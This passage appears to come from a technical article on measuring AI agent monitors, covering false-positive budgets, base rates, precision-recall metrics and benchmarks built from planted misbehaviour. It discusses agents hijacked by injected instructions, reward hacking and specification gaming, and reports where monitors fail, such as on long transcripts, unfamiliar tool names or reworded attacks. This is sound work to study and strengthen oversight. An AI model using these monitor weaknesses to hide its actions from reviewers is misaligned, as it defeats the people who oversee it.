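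A looser standard might be 100 false alarms a day, which one security officer could perhaps get through. But at most 2 of every 102 alarms would then be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention. This expectation rested on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Still, Axelsson sensibly concluded that the false-positive rate should be judged against the number of intrusions expected, not the number of false alarms possible.

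By this standard, several of the intrusion detectors with published test results had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although a few came close to what was needed. Axelsson acknowledged that the weak point was the prevalence, which he had guessed. The prevalence of misbehaviour among AI agents is also a guess today.

When misbehaviour is rare, the absence of an alarm also looks more reassuring than it is. In the 0.1% row of the table, 99.99% of the cases the monitor lets through are harmless, but 99.9% would be harmless without any monitor.

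### A budget from review capacity

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its reviewers can read 500 alerts. If nearly all the actions are harmless, the false-positive rate must stay at or below about 500/1,000,000, or 0.05%. Real catches use up some of the capacity too, so the exact limit for R alerts is

false-positive rate ≤ (R − πN × catch rate) / ((1 − π)N)

With ten harmful actions a day and a 90% catch rate, the monitor catches nine, and its false-positive rate can be at most 0.049%. With 1,000 harmful actions a day, it would catch 900, which is more than reviewers could read even if there were no false alerts. The company would then need more reviewers or agents that misbehave less, because no choice of threshold would fix the problem.

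With a budget of 0.05%, the workload is bearable, but too few alerts are real for them to be credible. With ten harmful actions a day, 9 of the 500 alerts would be real, a precision of 1.8%. If reviewers take alerts seriously only when at least half are real, the budget falls to nine false alerts a day, or 0.0009%, more than fifty times stricter. It isn't clear which limit applies to AI monitoring. Full-time reviewers may tolerate more false alerts than an officer with other duties, and a language model could do the first reading without human boredom, though it may make other mistakes.

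A team that cares most about credibility can constrain precision directly. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses such a criterion, maximising the catch rate subject to a cap on the share of alerts that are false. The team must also decide what to do with an alert that is probably false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" instead.

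### A budget from costs

Capacity is partly a choice, since a company can hire more reviewers. To find out how many alerts are worth reading, let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alert. The average cost of errors per case is

π × (1 − catch rate) × M + (1 − π) × false-positive rate × F

Now lower the threshold a little, so that the false-positive rate rises by a small amount Δ. The catch rate rises by Δ times the slope of the operating curve at that point. The change saves π × slope × Δ × M in misses and adds (1 − π) × Δ × F in false alerts, so it is worth making as long as

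slope > ((1 − π)/π) × (F/M)

The best threshold is where the two sides are equal. The slope of the curve is the likelihood ratio, so this is the same cutoff that Landy derived.

Monitor B from the previous section, which catches 70% at a 1% false-positive rate, shows how strongly the answer depends on prevalence. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, the normal model gives these settings:

| Prevalence | Slope required | Best false-positive rate | Catch rate there |
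| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.05 | 36% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 7.7% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.12% | 42% |

Every row uses the same monitor and costs. When misbehaviour is common, the company should read a third of all harmless traffic to catch almost all of the misbehaviour, but when misbehaviour is very rare, the company should accept missing more than half of it.

At a million actions a day, the false-positive rate of 0.12% in the last row means about 1,200 false alerts, but the reviewers can read only 500. That capacity limits the false-positive rate to 0.05%, where monitor B catches about 33% of misbehaviour and its curve has a slope of about 200, twice what the costs require. Reading one more alert would therefore prevent about twice as much harm as it costs, which is an argument for hiring more reviewers.

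Medical researchers have a convenient measure for the same trade-off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend net benefit, which comes from a method called decision curve analysis. The user first picks a threshold probability t, the lowest chance of harm at which it is worth acting. A doctor who would operate at a 10% chance of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Each false positive then counts as t/(1 − t) of a true positive, here one-ninth:

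net benefit = (catches − false alerts × t/(1 − t)) / all cases

One example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of those women and 164 of the others. Its net benefit is 414/894 minus a ninth of 164/894, or 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have scored 0.43. Although the model had an AUROC of 0.91, it was only slightly better at this threshold than treating everyone, because nearly half the women had a malignant tumour and the threshold counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

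AI monitoring is at the other extreme, where the alternative is to flag nothing, which has a net benefit of zero. Suppose a team will read up to 99 false alerts per catch, so t is 1%. For the monitor in the first table, at a prevalence of 0.1%, the net benefit per million cases is 900 − 9,990/99, or about 799 catches. At a prevalence of 0.001%, it is 9 − 10,000/99, or about −92. At that prevalence, the team would do better to switch the monitor off or raise its threshold. This is easy to check, because net benefit is positive exactly when precision is higher than t.

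A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t, so people who disagree about how to weigh false alerts against missed harm can see whether their disagreement matters. The method assumes that every false alert is equally bad, but the 501st alert is much worse than the first if nobody is left to read it. Van Calster and colleagues also apply t to the model's estimated probabilities. A monitor's score of 70 out of 100 rarely means a 70% chance of harm, so developers would first have to calibrate the scores to the prevalence of harm in live traffic.

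Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixing a minimum sensitivity or specificity in advance, because the right level of either depends on prevalence and on the level of the other. This is a fair criticism of a false-positive budget of 1% or 0.1% chosen because it is a round number. It applies less to a budget based on the number of reviewers.

### Actions, sessions and days

Gao's figures for short tasks showed that a low rate per action can hide a much higher rate per task, and real sessions can be far longer. Anthropic's 0.4% for auto mode is a rate per action. In a session of 200 actions, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is

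1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 55%

A developer could say that the same monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 250 or that it interrupts more than half of long harmless sessions. To interrupt only 1% of those sessions, it would need a false-positive rate per action of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. If errors cluster, fewer sessions have a false alert, but the affected sessions have several.

Counting by session also inflates the catch rate. Suppose the monitor flags a session whenever it flags any action in it, but cannot detect real attacks. It would still flag about 55% of the harmful sessions because of false alerts on their harmless actions, and a report could wrongly count these as catches. An evaluator can detect this problem by checking the false-positive rate for sessions, which would also be about 55%, or by checking whether the monitor flagged the harmful step itself.

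AlignmentCheck is a released monitor that uses a language model to judge an agent's actions one by one. According to Abbasi and colleagues, it flags a whole trace if it flags any step. Its false-positive rate could therefore be much lower on a benchmark with short tasks than on sessions that last all day.

Axelsson had the same difficulty choosing a unit for log records. Grouping ten records into one event turned a million records a day into 100,000 events, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant 100 false alarms a day when applied to events and 1,000 when applied to records. Axelsson left the choice of unit as an open problem and suspected that different kinds of intrusion need different units. The natural unit for a review team is whatever a reviewer handles as one piece of work, and for a monitor that blocks actions it is each interruption.

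### Two stages

Few monitors can meet a budget of 0.05% on their own at a price that allows them to read everything. The usual answer is a two-stage pipeline like auto mode's, with a cheap filter followed by a careful check. Here is an invented example for a million actions, ten of them harmful:

| | Actions read | Share of harmful flagged | Share of harmless flagged | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
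| First stage | 1,000,000 | 98% | 5% | about 50,000 |
| Second stage | about 50,000 | 92% | 1% | about 510 |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.05% | about 510 |

The two stages' rates multiply, giving a combined catch rate of 90% (98% × 92%) and a false-positive rate of 0.05% (5% × 1%). Compute now limits how many false alerts the first stage can raise, while human review time limits only false alerts from the second stage. If a careful check uses 100 times as much compute as a cheap one, the pipeline uses about 6% of the compute needed to check everything carefully.

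The first stage also raises the share of harmful actions reaching the second. About one in 5,000 of the 50,000 actions it passes on is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 at the start. The second stage can therefore have a false-positive rate twenty times that of a single monitor with the same precision.

The second stage receives only what the first stage flags, so the pipeline can never catch more than 98% of misbehaviour, however good the second stage is. The developer should therefore set the first threshold low. The arithmetic also assumes that the second stage's 1% false-positive rate holds for the harmless actions that the first stage flagged, which are mostly hard negatives. A rate measured on ordinary traffic will usually be too low. One detector in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 12% of ordinary harmless traces but 39% of hard negatives. If the two stages use models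 of the same family with similar instructions, they may well flag the same harmless actions. If the second stage flagged 10% of what it received instead of 1%, reviewers would face 5,000 alerts a day.

### How many harmless cases a claim needs

If a monitor raises no false alarms in 300 harmless cases, then by Gao's formula we can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. In general, n independent cases without a false alarm give an upper bound of about 3/n. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 cases, the 0.05% budget about 6,000, and Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 about 300,000.

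These minimums assume a test with no false alarms. One false alarm in 3,000 cases raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.16%. A monitor also has to be much better than its target to pass such a test reliably. If its true false-positive rate is 0.02%, well within a 0.05% budget, it will still fail a 6,000-case test about 70% of the time by raising at least one false alarm. With 50,000 cases, the developer could allow up to 16 false alarms, and the same monitor would pass about 97% of the time.

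Precision can drop sharply when attacks are rare. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless traces, so its precision in the test was 100%. They reported an upper bound of 0.4% on its false-positive rate and a lower bound of 77% on its precision at a 2% attack rate. If one trace in 1,000 were an attack, the same false-positive bound would reduce the lower bound on precision to about 15%.

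All of this assumes that the cases are independent. At worst, 3,000 actions drawn from 15 long sessions might provide little more information than 15 independent cases, so a careful report also gives the number of sessions and users.

Harmless cases are easy to collect because, when misbehaviour is rare, almost all live traffic is harmless. This also means that a monitor's false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of live traffic it flags. If it flags 400 of a million actions, the rate on that traffic is at most about 0.04%, and developers can establish this without labelling any actions. Developers with real users can therefore measure very low false-positive rates, which researchers can't do with a benchmark of a few hundred harmless tasks.

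### Few harmful cases

For the catch rate the shortage is on the other side, because harmful cases are hard to find or expensive to make. The table gives standard exact 95% intervals for a monitor that catches 90% of them:

| Harmful cases | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

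When two monitors are tested on the same attacks, only the attacks that one catches and the other misses help show which is better. Suppose one monitor catches 45 of 50 attacks and another catches 40 of the same 50. If the first catches seven that the second misses, and the second catches two that the first misses, the five extra catches are weak evidence that the first is better, because two equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

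Setting the threshold adds more noise to the measured catch rate. In a test with 3,000 harmless cases, the three highest-scoring ones determine the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate, so replacing one of them may change the catch rate sharply.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Because precision matters so much when misbehaviour is rare, many researchers prefer to plot it directly. A precision-recall curve shows precision against the catch rate (recall) as the threshold changes, and the area under it, the AUPRC, is a common alternative to AUROC.

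Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argued that a ROC curve can look too optimistic when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, because even a large increase in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate. They also proved that, on a given set of cases, one monitor's ROC curve lies above another's throughout if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. The areas under the two kinds of curve (AUROC and AUPRC) can therefore rank two monitors differently only if their curves cross. In the paper's example, with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases, one monitor has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of 0.038. The first has the higher AUPRC because it ranks over half the positives near the top, so a review team with little time would want that one.

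In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used simulations to show that precision can fall as negatives become more common, even at the same point on the operating curve. At one such point, a classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flagged 16% of negatives. With 1,000 negatives, it raised 160 false positives, for a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, it raised 1,600, and precision fell to about 25%. They also re-tested gene-finding programs on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054, about half that of a program with an AUROC of 0.772.

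Preferring precision-recall curves is now standard advice. The guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes them as often more informative for skewed data. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same view of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that rarity makes AUPRC the better measure for comparing models. They consider a harmless case ranked just above a harmful one and work out how much swapping the two improves each measure. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more near the top. The right choice of measure therefore depends on the use and not on the prevalence. They recommend AUROC where misses are serious or the use is unknown,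 and AUPRC where false positives are costly and only the top candidates matter, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

They also proved, under restrictive assumptions, that AUPRC favours improvements in groups where positives are more common. For AI monitors, this suggests that a developer who selected by AUPRC might end up with a monitor tuned to the agents that misbehave most often and less effective on those that rarely misbehave.

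Their literature search found 424 papers that repeated the claim, 167 of them without a citation. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the curve but never said its area was the better score.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) add that anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the operating curve. The area under the precision-recall curve, however, changes with the share of positives in the test, and they found no simple correction for this. They suggest comparing performance among the highest scores by the partial area under the operating curve at low false-positive rates.

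A team that can read 500 alerts a day has to set a high threshold, however much it fears misses. The critics are right about rarity, but their advice to use AUROC where misses do serious harm assumes that users who fear misses will set a low threshold, so it doesn't suit most AI monitoring. Mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most to the team, so AUPRC is a better rough guide than AUROC, provided the prevalence is realistic. Abbasi and colleagues calculate precision at each threshold for a stated attack rate instead of the share of attacks in their test set, and they also report AUROC. A team that knows its alert budget can judge a monitor more directly by its catch rate at that budget than by AUPRC or AUROC.

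## Benchmarks with planted misbehaviour

Nobody knows which cases in live traffic are harmful, so researchers build benchmarks from transcripts in which they have planted misbehaviour or labelled it by hand. A monitor judges every transcript without seeing the labels, and the researchers count its catches, misses, false alarms and correct passes. Only benchmarks give both the miss rate and the false alarm rate directly.

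### How researchers build the cases

Most benchmarks pair misbehaving responses with harmless ones. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang and colleagues matched each of 1,505 misbehaving responses with a harmless response to the same task, for 3,010 cases in all. Because both responses in a pair share a topic, a monitor can't do well just by reacting to alarming subjects.

The method of planting depended on the type of misbehaviour. The unsafe code examples came from existing pairs of secure and insecure programs. The bias examples added a misleading hint to a question with a known answer, such as a user's claim to be certain of a wrong option. A response counted as misbehaviour if it followed the hint and as harmless if it resisted it. For specification gaming, in which a model appears to complete a task while defeating its purpose, two experts had to agree on the label.

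*ATBench* (2026) also pairs safe and unsafe cases, but each case is a whole agent run, written by a model and checked by people. Each label covers the entire run, so a monitor that flags the wrong step of an unsafe run still gets credit for a catch. HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), covers reward hacking, which means getting a high score by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. It is stricter than ATBench because the monitor has to name the commands responsible. Its transcripts come from real agents, and some of the hacks were not planted.

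### A test with nothing harmless in it

Some benchmarks contain only cases that a monitor should flag. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors could find decisions by a coding agent that its user ought to check. Their benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each. In one part, they deleted requirements from a task document, so the code contained choices that the document no longer covered. In another, they changed five behaviours of a program in ways that its existing tests didn't detect. The third part uses real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, but the monitor doesn't see the objection.

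Every example in the main tests contains something to find, and the instructions for the real sessions told the monitor so. The main tests therefore can't show how often a monitor raises an alarm over nothing. Sun and colleagues recognised this and added a separate test, in which each part had 50 examples that warranted a warning and 50 that didn't. Three models gave yes-or-no verdicts, first from the raw material and then with a method that groups related evidence before the monitor reads it. These are the results for two of the three parts:

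| Model and input | Altered programs: catch rate | Altered programs: false-positive rate | Real sessions: catch rate | Real sessions: false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw | 84% | 52% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, grouped | 86% | 58% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, raw | 86% | 38% | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, grouped | 88% | 22% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, raw | 72% | 24% | 46% | 36% |
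| GLM-5.3, grouped | 76% | 12% | 54% | 16% |

In the main test on real sessions, Luna scored highest of these three models when reading raw transcripts. It scored 0.460 out of 1 for identifying the right decision, against 0.443 for GLM-5.3 and 0.420 for Kimi K3. In the added test, Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that warranted a warning and 88% of those that didn't, which is hardly better than flagging at random. The main test measures whether a model can identify which decision matters, while the added test measures whether it can tell if any does, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other. In practice, a monitor must first judge whether a session warrants a warning, and readers could not have predicted Luna's performance on that task from the main results.

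Grouping the evidence raised the catch rate in all nine comparisons and lowered the false-positive rate in eight. Because both rates improved in those eight, there is no need to match false-positive rates before comparing them. The exception was Luna on altered programs, where grouping led it to catch one more case and raise three more false alarms.

All of these rates are rough because they come from only 50 harmless examples. GLM-5.3's 12% is six false alarms, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%.

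### One operating point per model

Yang and colleagues ran 22 language models, 12 proprietary and 10 open, on *AutoMonitor-Bench*. The models are now old, but their pattern of errors is still informative. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to flag more harmless cases, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates.

Different thresholds would produce such a correlation even among models equally able to tell the cases apart. But the models also differed in ability, since many had both more misses and more false alarms than some other model in the test. An evaluator can rule out those models without any matching.

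The benchmark can't show which of the remaining models is better. GPT-5-Mini missed few cases but raised moderately more false alarms, while GPT-oss-120b rarely flagged anything harmless. Each model gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and Yang and colleagues say they didn't study confidence scores, so the models can't be compared at the same false-positive rate.

The same problem affects the comparison of instructions. In one version, the monitor had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported. For openly unsafe responses, this reduced misses noticeably, but false alarms rose sharply. Looking for quotations may have helped the models detect more misbehaviour, or it may just have made them more likely to flag responses, which a lower threshold would have done more simply.

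One of the monitors, a small Qwen model trained on question-answering examples of biased responses, had low miss rates in almost every category but also flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless cases.

### Long transcripts

Most benchmark transcripts are short compared with a day of agent work. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) inserted irrelevant searches to lengthen runs of a simulated banking task, the longest to more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each harmful run had a harmless counterpart that differed only in the violation. Monitors built on seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5.

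Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher scores than harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average difference between the two had nearly disappeared by 50,000 tokens. This is worse than a badly set threshold, because no threshold can separate the two kinds of run if they get the same scores.

*Paranoid Monitors* argues that AUROC misses a general rise in suspicion, so its main measure is the difference in average scores, which it calls the suspicion gap. But the gap can also miss such a rise. If every run, harmful or not, scored one point higher, neither measure would change. The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold would rise, so it is the better measure of paranoia.

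In the proposed remedy, one model extracts a list of relevant facts from the transcript and another judges only that list. For most kinds of violation, this brought the gap back above 1.5 points in the longest runs. However, the extraction step had separate instructions for each of the four kinds of violation in the test, while the standard monitor had one general instruction to look for anything suspicious. Part of the improvement may come from knowing what to look for, an advantage that a deployed monitor wouldn't have against an unexpected violation.

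Newer models also have trouble with long transcripts, though the evidence is about misses. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than in the original short transcripts. The researchers adjusted each model's instructions until it flagged under 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the rate precisely, so they trust comparisons of one model at different lengths more than comparisons between models. Even for one model, it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from worse discrimination and how much from more reluctance to flag. Measuring the false-positive rate precisely at each length would separate the two.

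An average over models can also hide which ones are affected. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, found a related weakness on a benchmark that combines several reward-hacking datasets. On the two datasets of long, tool-using runs, the four strongest models with complete results had catch rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, but their accuracy was only 11 to 16 points lower. Quan and colleagues warn that the tasks, formats and kinds of misbehaviour differed as well as the length. They excluded transcripts over 32,000 tokens, so they didn't test the lengths at which *Paranoid Monitors* found the worst results.

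### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues checked most thoroughly what a benchmark score means in practice. Their detectors read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends and look for signs that the agent was hijacked by instructions hidden in something it read, such as an email.

Abbasi and colleagues' first benchmark, AgentDrift, consists of synthetic runs in five domains, including email, banking and coding. The test set had 831 attacked runs and 825 harmless ones, including 225 hard negatives. For the detectors they trained, they set the threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that judges an agent's actions one by one. They kept its own decision rule and ran it with two language models.

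| Detector | AUROC | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of runs are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
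| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

On a test set where half the sessions were attacks, the logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879, and about 80% of its alerts were real. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector would raise about twelve false alerts for every real one, and an analyst would have to look at a fifth of all sessions.

The 7.6% figure falls to 3.9% against hard negatives alone and rises to 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs alone. That range is as large as the effect of changing the attack rate from 1% to a little over 3%. People argue about prevalence because they know it is uncertain, but they seldom mention the mix of harmless cases, which matters as much here.

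The word-frequency classifier raised no false alarms. But when Abbasi and colleagues ran their AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacking attempts that Gao also used, every detector performed at chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on part of AgentDojo and tested on other tasks in it, so the benchmark wasn't simply too hard.

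The detectors had probably learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs but in only 5% of attacked ones, an accident of the templates that generated the text. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the planted attacks appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run. A rule that looked only for those phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998 but would be useless against an attacker who worded the instructions differently.

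The detectors also did worse with unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from the detectors at test time. The neural network outperformed the logistic regression until about half the tools were unfamiliar, and did worse than it beyond that. With every tool name hidden and the thresholds unchanged, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 74% for the neural network. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this problem in the neural network. A company that adds new tools to its agents could therefore send its reviewers many more false alerts even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

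AlignmentCheck hadn't trained on either benchmark, and it did carry over. On AgentDojo its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. The released decision rule turned these nearly equal AUROCs into very different operating points:

| AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of runs are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
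| With Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |

With Llama, more than nine in ten alerts would be false. That figure applies to the released rule, and the monitor's underlying scores would allow a stricter threshold. With Claude, precision is much higher but uncertain (95% interval: 20% to 59%), and it was only 5.4% on AgentDrift.

The released monitor flags any step for which it gets no usable answer, so the Claude version's false positives include steps that Claude refused to judge. Excluding these refusals would lower its false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Refusals can be far more common. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess at least 80% of the cases for one kind of violation, whatever their length. Counting those refusals as alerts would give it a high catch rate even though it hadn't assessed most of the cases.

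Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. They built most of the detectors themselves, so the failures don't show that any particular published detector would fail. They ran AlignmentCheck without the input filter that normally accompanies it, and its developer, Meta, had evaluated it on AgentDojo, which may inflate its score there. Only 392 of the AgentDojo runs were harmless. Still, the precision figures at a 2% attack rate follow arithmetically from the two error rates, and any detector with a 17% false-positive rate will have low precision at that attack rate.

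### What research papers report

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test cases. None varied that share to test the effect of rarer attacks. Only four reported a threshold-free measure, such as an AUROC or a curve. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The evaluation of a detector called Trajectory Guard did use outside datasets, but these contained no harmless runs, so it could report only a catch rate for them. The audit used a targeted rather than systematic search and may have missed better work.

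A high share of attacks is particularly misleading with F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of cases that are harmful, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.04 on a test set with 2% attacks, 0.67 with 50%, and 0.93 with 86.3%, the highest share in the audit. An F1 of 0.93 on that last test set would therefore be no better than flagging everything. The MCPShield paper, which used that test set, also reports AUROC and false-positive rates, so readers can tell whether its detector does better than that.

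*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict, from the innocent-looking early steps of a plan, that the plan will end in something unethical. Half of its 1,000 cases do. The smallest model in the main results, Qwen3-0.6B, has an F1 of 0.667 in each of the five subject areas, the same score a monitor would get by flagging every case. A Qwen model about seven times its size averages 0.510, and three purpose-built safety classifiers score between 0.175 and 0.261. Choosing among these models by F1 would mean picking Qwen3-0.6B, which apparently has not learned to tell the unethical plans from the rest.

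Accuracy has similar gaps. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports that language models could tell malicious from harmless intentions with up to 86% accuracy. If half the cases were malicious, a monitor with that accuracy could catch 72% of them with no false alarms, or catch all of them while flagging 28% of harmless cases. *SafePred* (2026) reports 90.6% accuracy and a 4.5% false-positive rate for its own monitor. A reader can work out the catch rate from these figures only if they know the share of unsafe steps. It would be 86% if half the steps were unsafe and 47% if a tenth were.

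*StepGuard* (2026) compares monitors by accuracy and F1 on recorded runs, then measures how much risk and useful work remain when the monitors guard live agents. *OSGuard* (2026) reports accuracy and an F1 averaged over three labels, and adds precision and recall for some monitors. These extra figures are useful because they show, for example, that one Claude-based monitor was right 77% of the time when it called an action unsafe but found only 48% of the unsafe actions.

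A very bad monitor is easy to recognise when a paper gives both error rates. *BenchShield* (2026) asked a language model to spot reward hacking from transcripts alone, without records from the machine the agent ran on. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, so it was more likely to flag a legitimate run than a hack. *DreamGuard* (2026) also reports a catch rate and a false-positive rate. It counts a run as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step, so neither rate would apply to much longer runs.

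A few papers set a monitor's threshold to allow a chosen rate of false positives. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives each monitor's catch rate at a threshold meant to produce 5% false positives. It used the same cases to choose the monitors' instructions, set the threshold and report the results, so the false-positive rate could well be higher on new cases. Some AI control studies, which test safeguards on the assumption that a model may be working against its operators, also fix the false-positive rate in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents* fixes it at 1%.

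Even when monitors are set to the same target false-positive rate, readers have to check the actual rates. In one of Gao's tests, with thresholds meant for a 10% false-positive rate, a monitor that used observable features caught 66.6% of harmful cases and one that used activations caught 64.6%. Their actual false-positive rates were 5.0% and 2.0%, so the first monitor's small lead probably came from its looser threshold.

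Gao also tried training a monitor to do well at false-positive rates below 10% instead of over the whole curve. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of harmful cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at 5% did worse than the original. These results were exploratory, and Gao had already examined the test set.

Another approach is to estimate what share of alerts would be correct in use. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fabricated references in academic papers and calculates their precision at prevalences of 1% to 5%. At 2% prevalence, only 4% of GPT-5.1's alerts would be correct. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) instead fixes the number of alerts, and finds that half are false when its detector flags 10% of runs.

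The table summarises the main measures in these papers and whether they allow a comparison of monitors at the same false-positive rate.

| Paper | Main measures | Matched comparison possible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* | Accuracy | No |
| *PreAct-Bench* | F1 | No |
| *StepGuard* | Accuracy and F1 on recorded runs | No |
| *OSGuard* | Accuracy, averaged F1, some precision and recall | No |
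| *SafePred* | Accuracy and false-positive rate | No |
| *DreamGuard* | Catch rate, false-positive rate and F1 at one threshold | Only if one monitor is better on both rates |
| Yang and colleagues (*AutoMonitor-Bench*) | Miss rate and false-positive rate | Only if one monitor is better on both rates |
| *HALLMARK* | Catch rate, false-positive rate, precision at stated prevalences | Only if one monitor is better on both rates |
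| Quan and colleagues | AUROC, full curves, false-positive rate at a shared threshold | Yes, from the curves |
| *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* | AUROC, catch rate at a threshold set for 5% | Yes, near 5% |
| Gao | AUROC, catch rates at thresholds set for 5% and 10% | Roughly, after checking the actual rates |

Quan and colleagues' results show why monitors should be compared at the same false-positive rate rather than the same threshold. At a threshold of 50 out of 100, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of harmless cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2%. GPT-5 Nano's scores were generally higher, so part of its poor performance came from the threshold. But its whole operating curve was also lower than those of the best models, which a table of accuracies at one threshold couldn't have shown.

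These habits are older than AI monitoring. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) audited 30 papers in the field for a list of mistakes that included the base-rate fallacy, unsuitable performance measures and testing only in the laboratory. Each mistake on the list affected between 17% and 90% of the papers.

Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors. The 49 who replied represented 13 of the 30 papers and may have been more receptive than the rest. Of these, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy was common in the field, but only 46% thought it easy to avoid. Although the arithmetic is easy, finding the real prevalence is much harder. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) examines whether language models can help reviewers by spotting signs of these mistakes in a paper's text.

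### What planted cases can't show

Researchers choose the share of harmful cases in a benchmark, so it provides no evidence about prevalence in live traffic. Readers can put their own estimate of prevalence into the precision formula. *HALLMARK* points out that a change in prevalence leaves the ranking of the tools the same but can change whether any of them is usable. The ranking by precision stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of catch rate to false-positive rate. A ranking by the weighted total of errors can change, because false alerts make up more of that total when harmful cases are rare.

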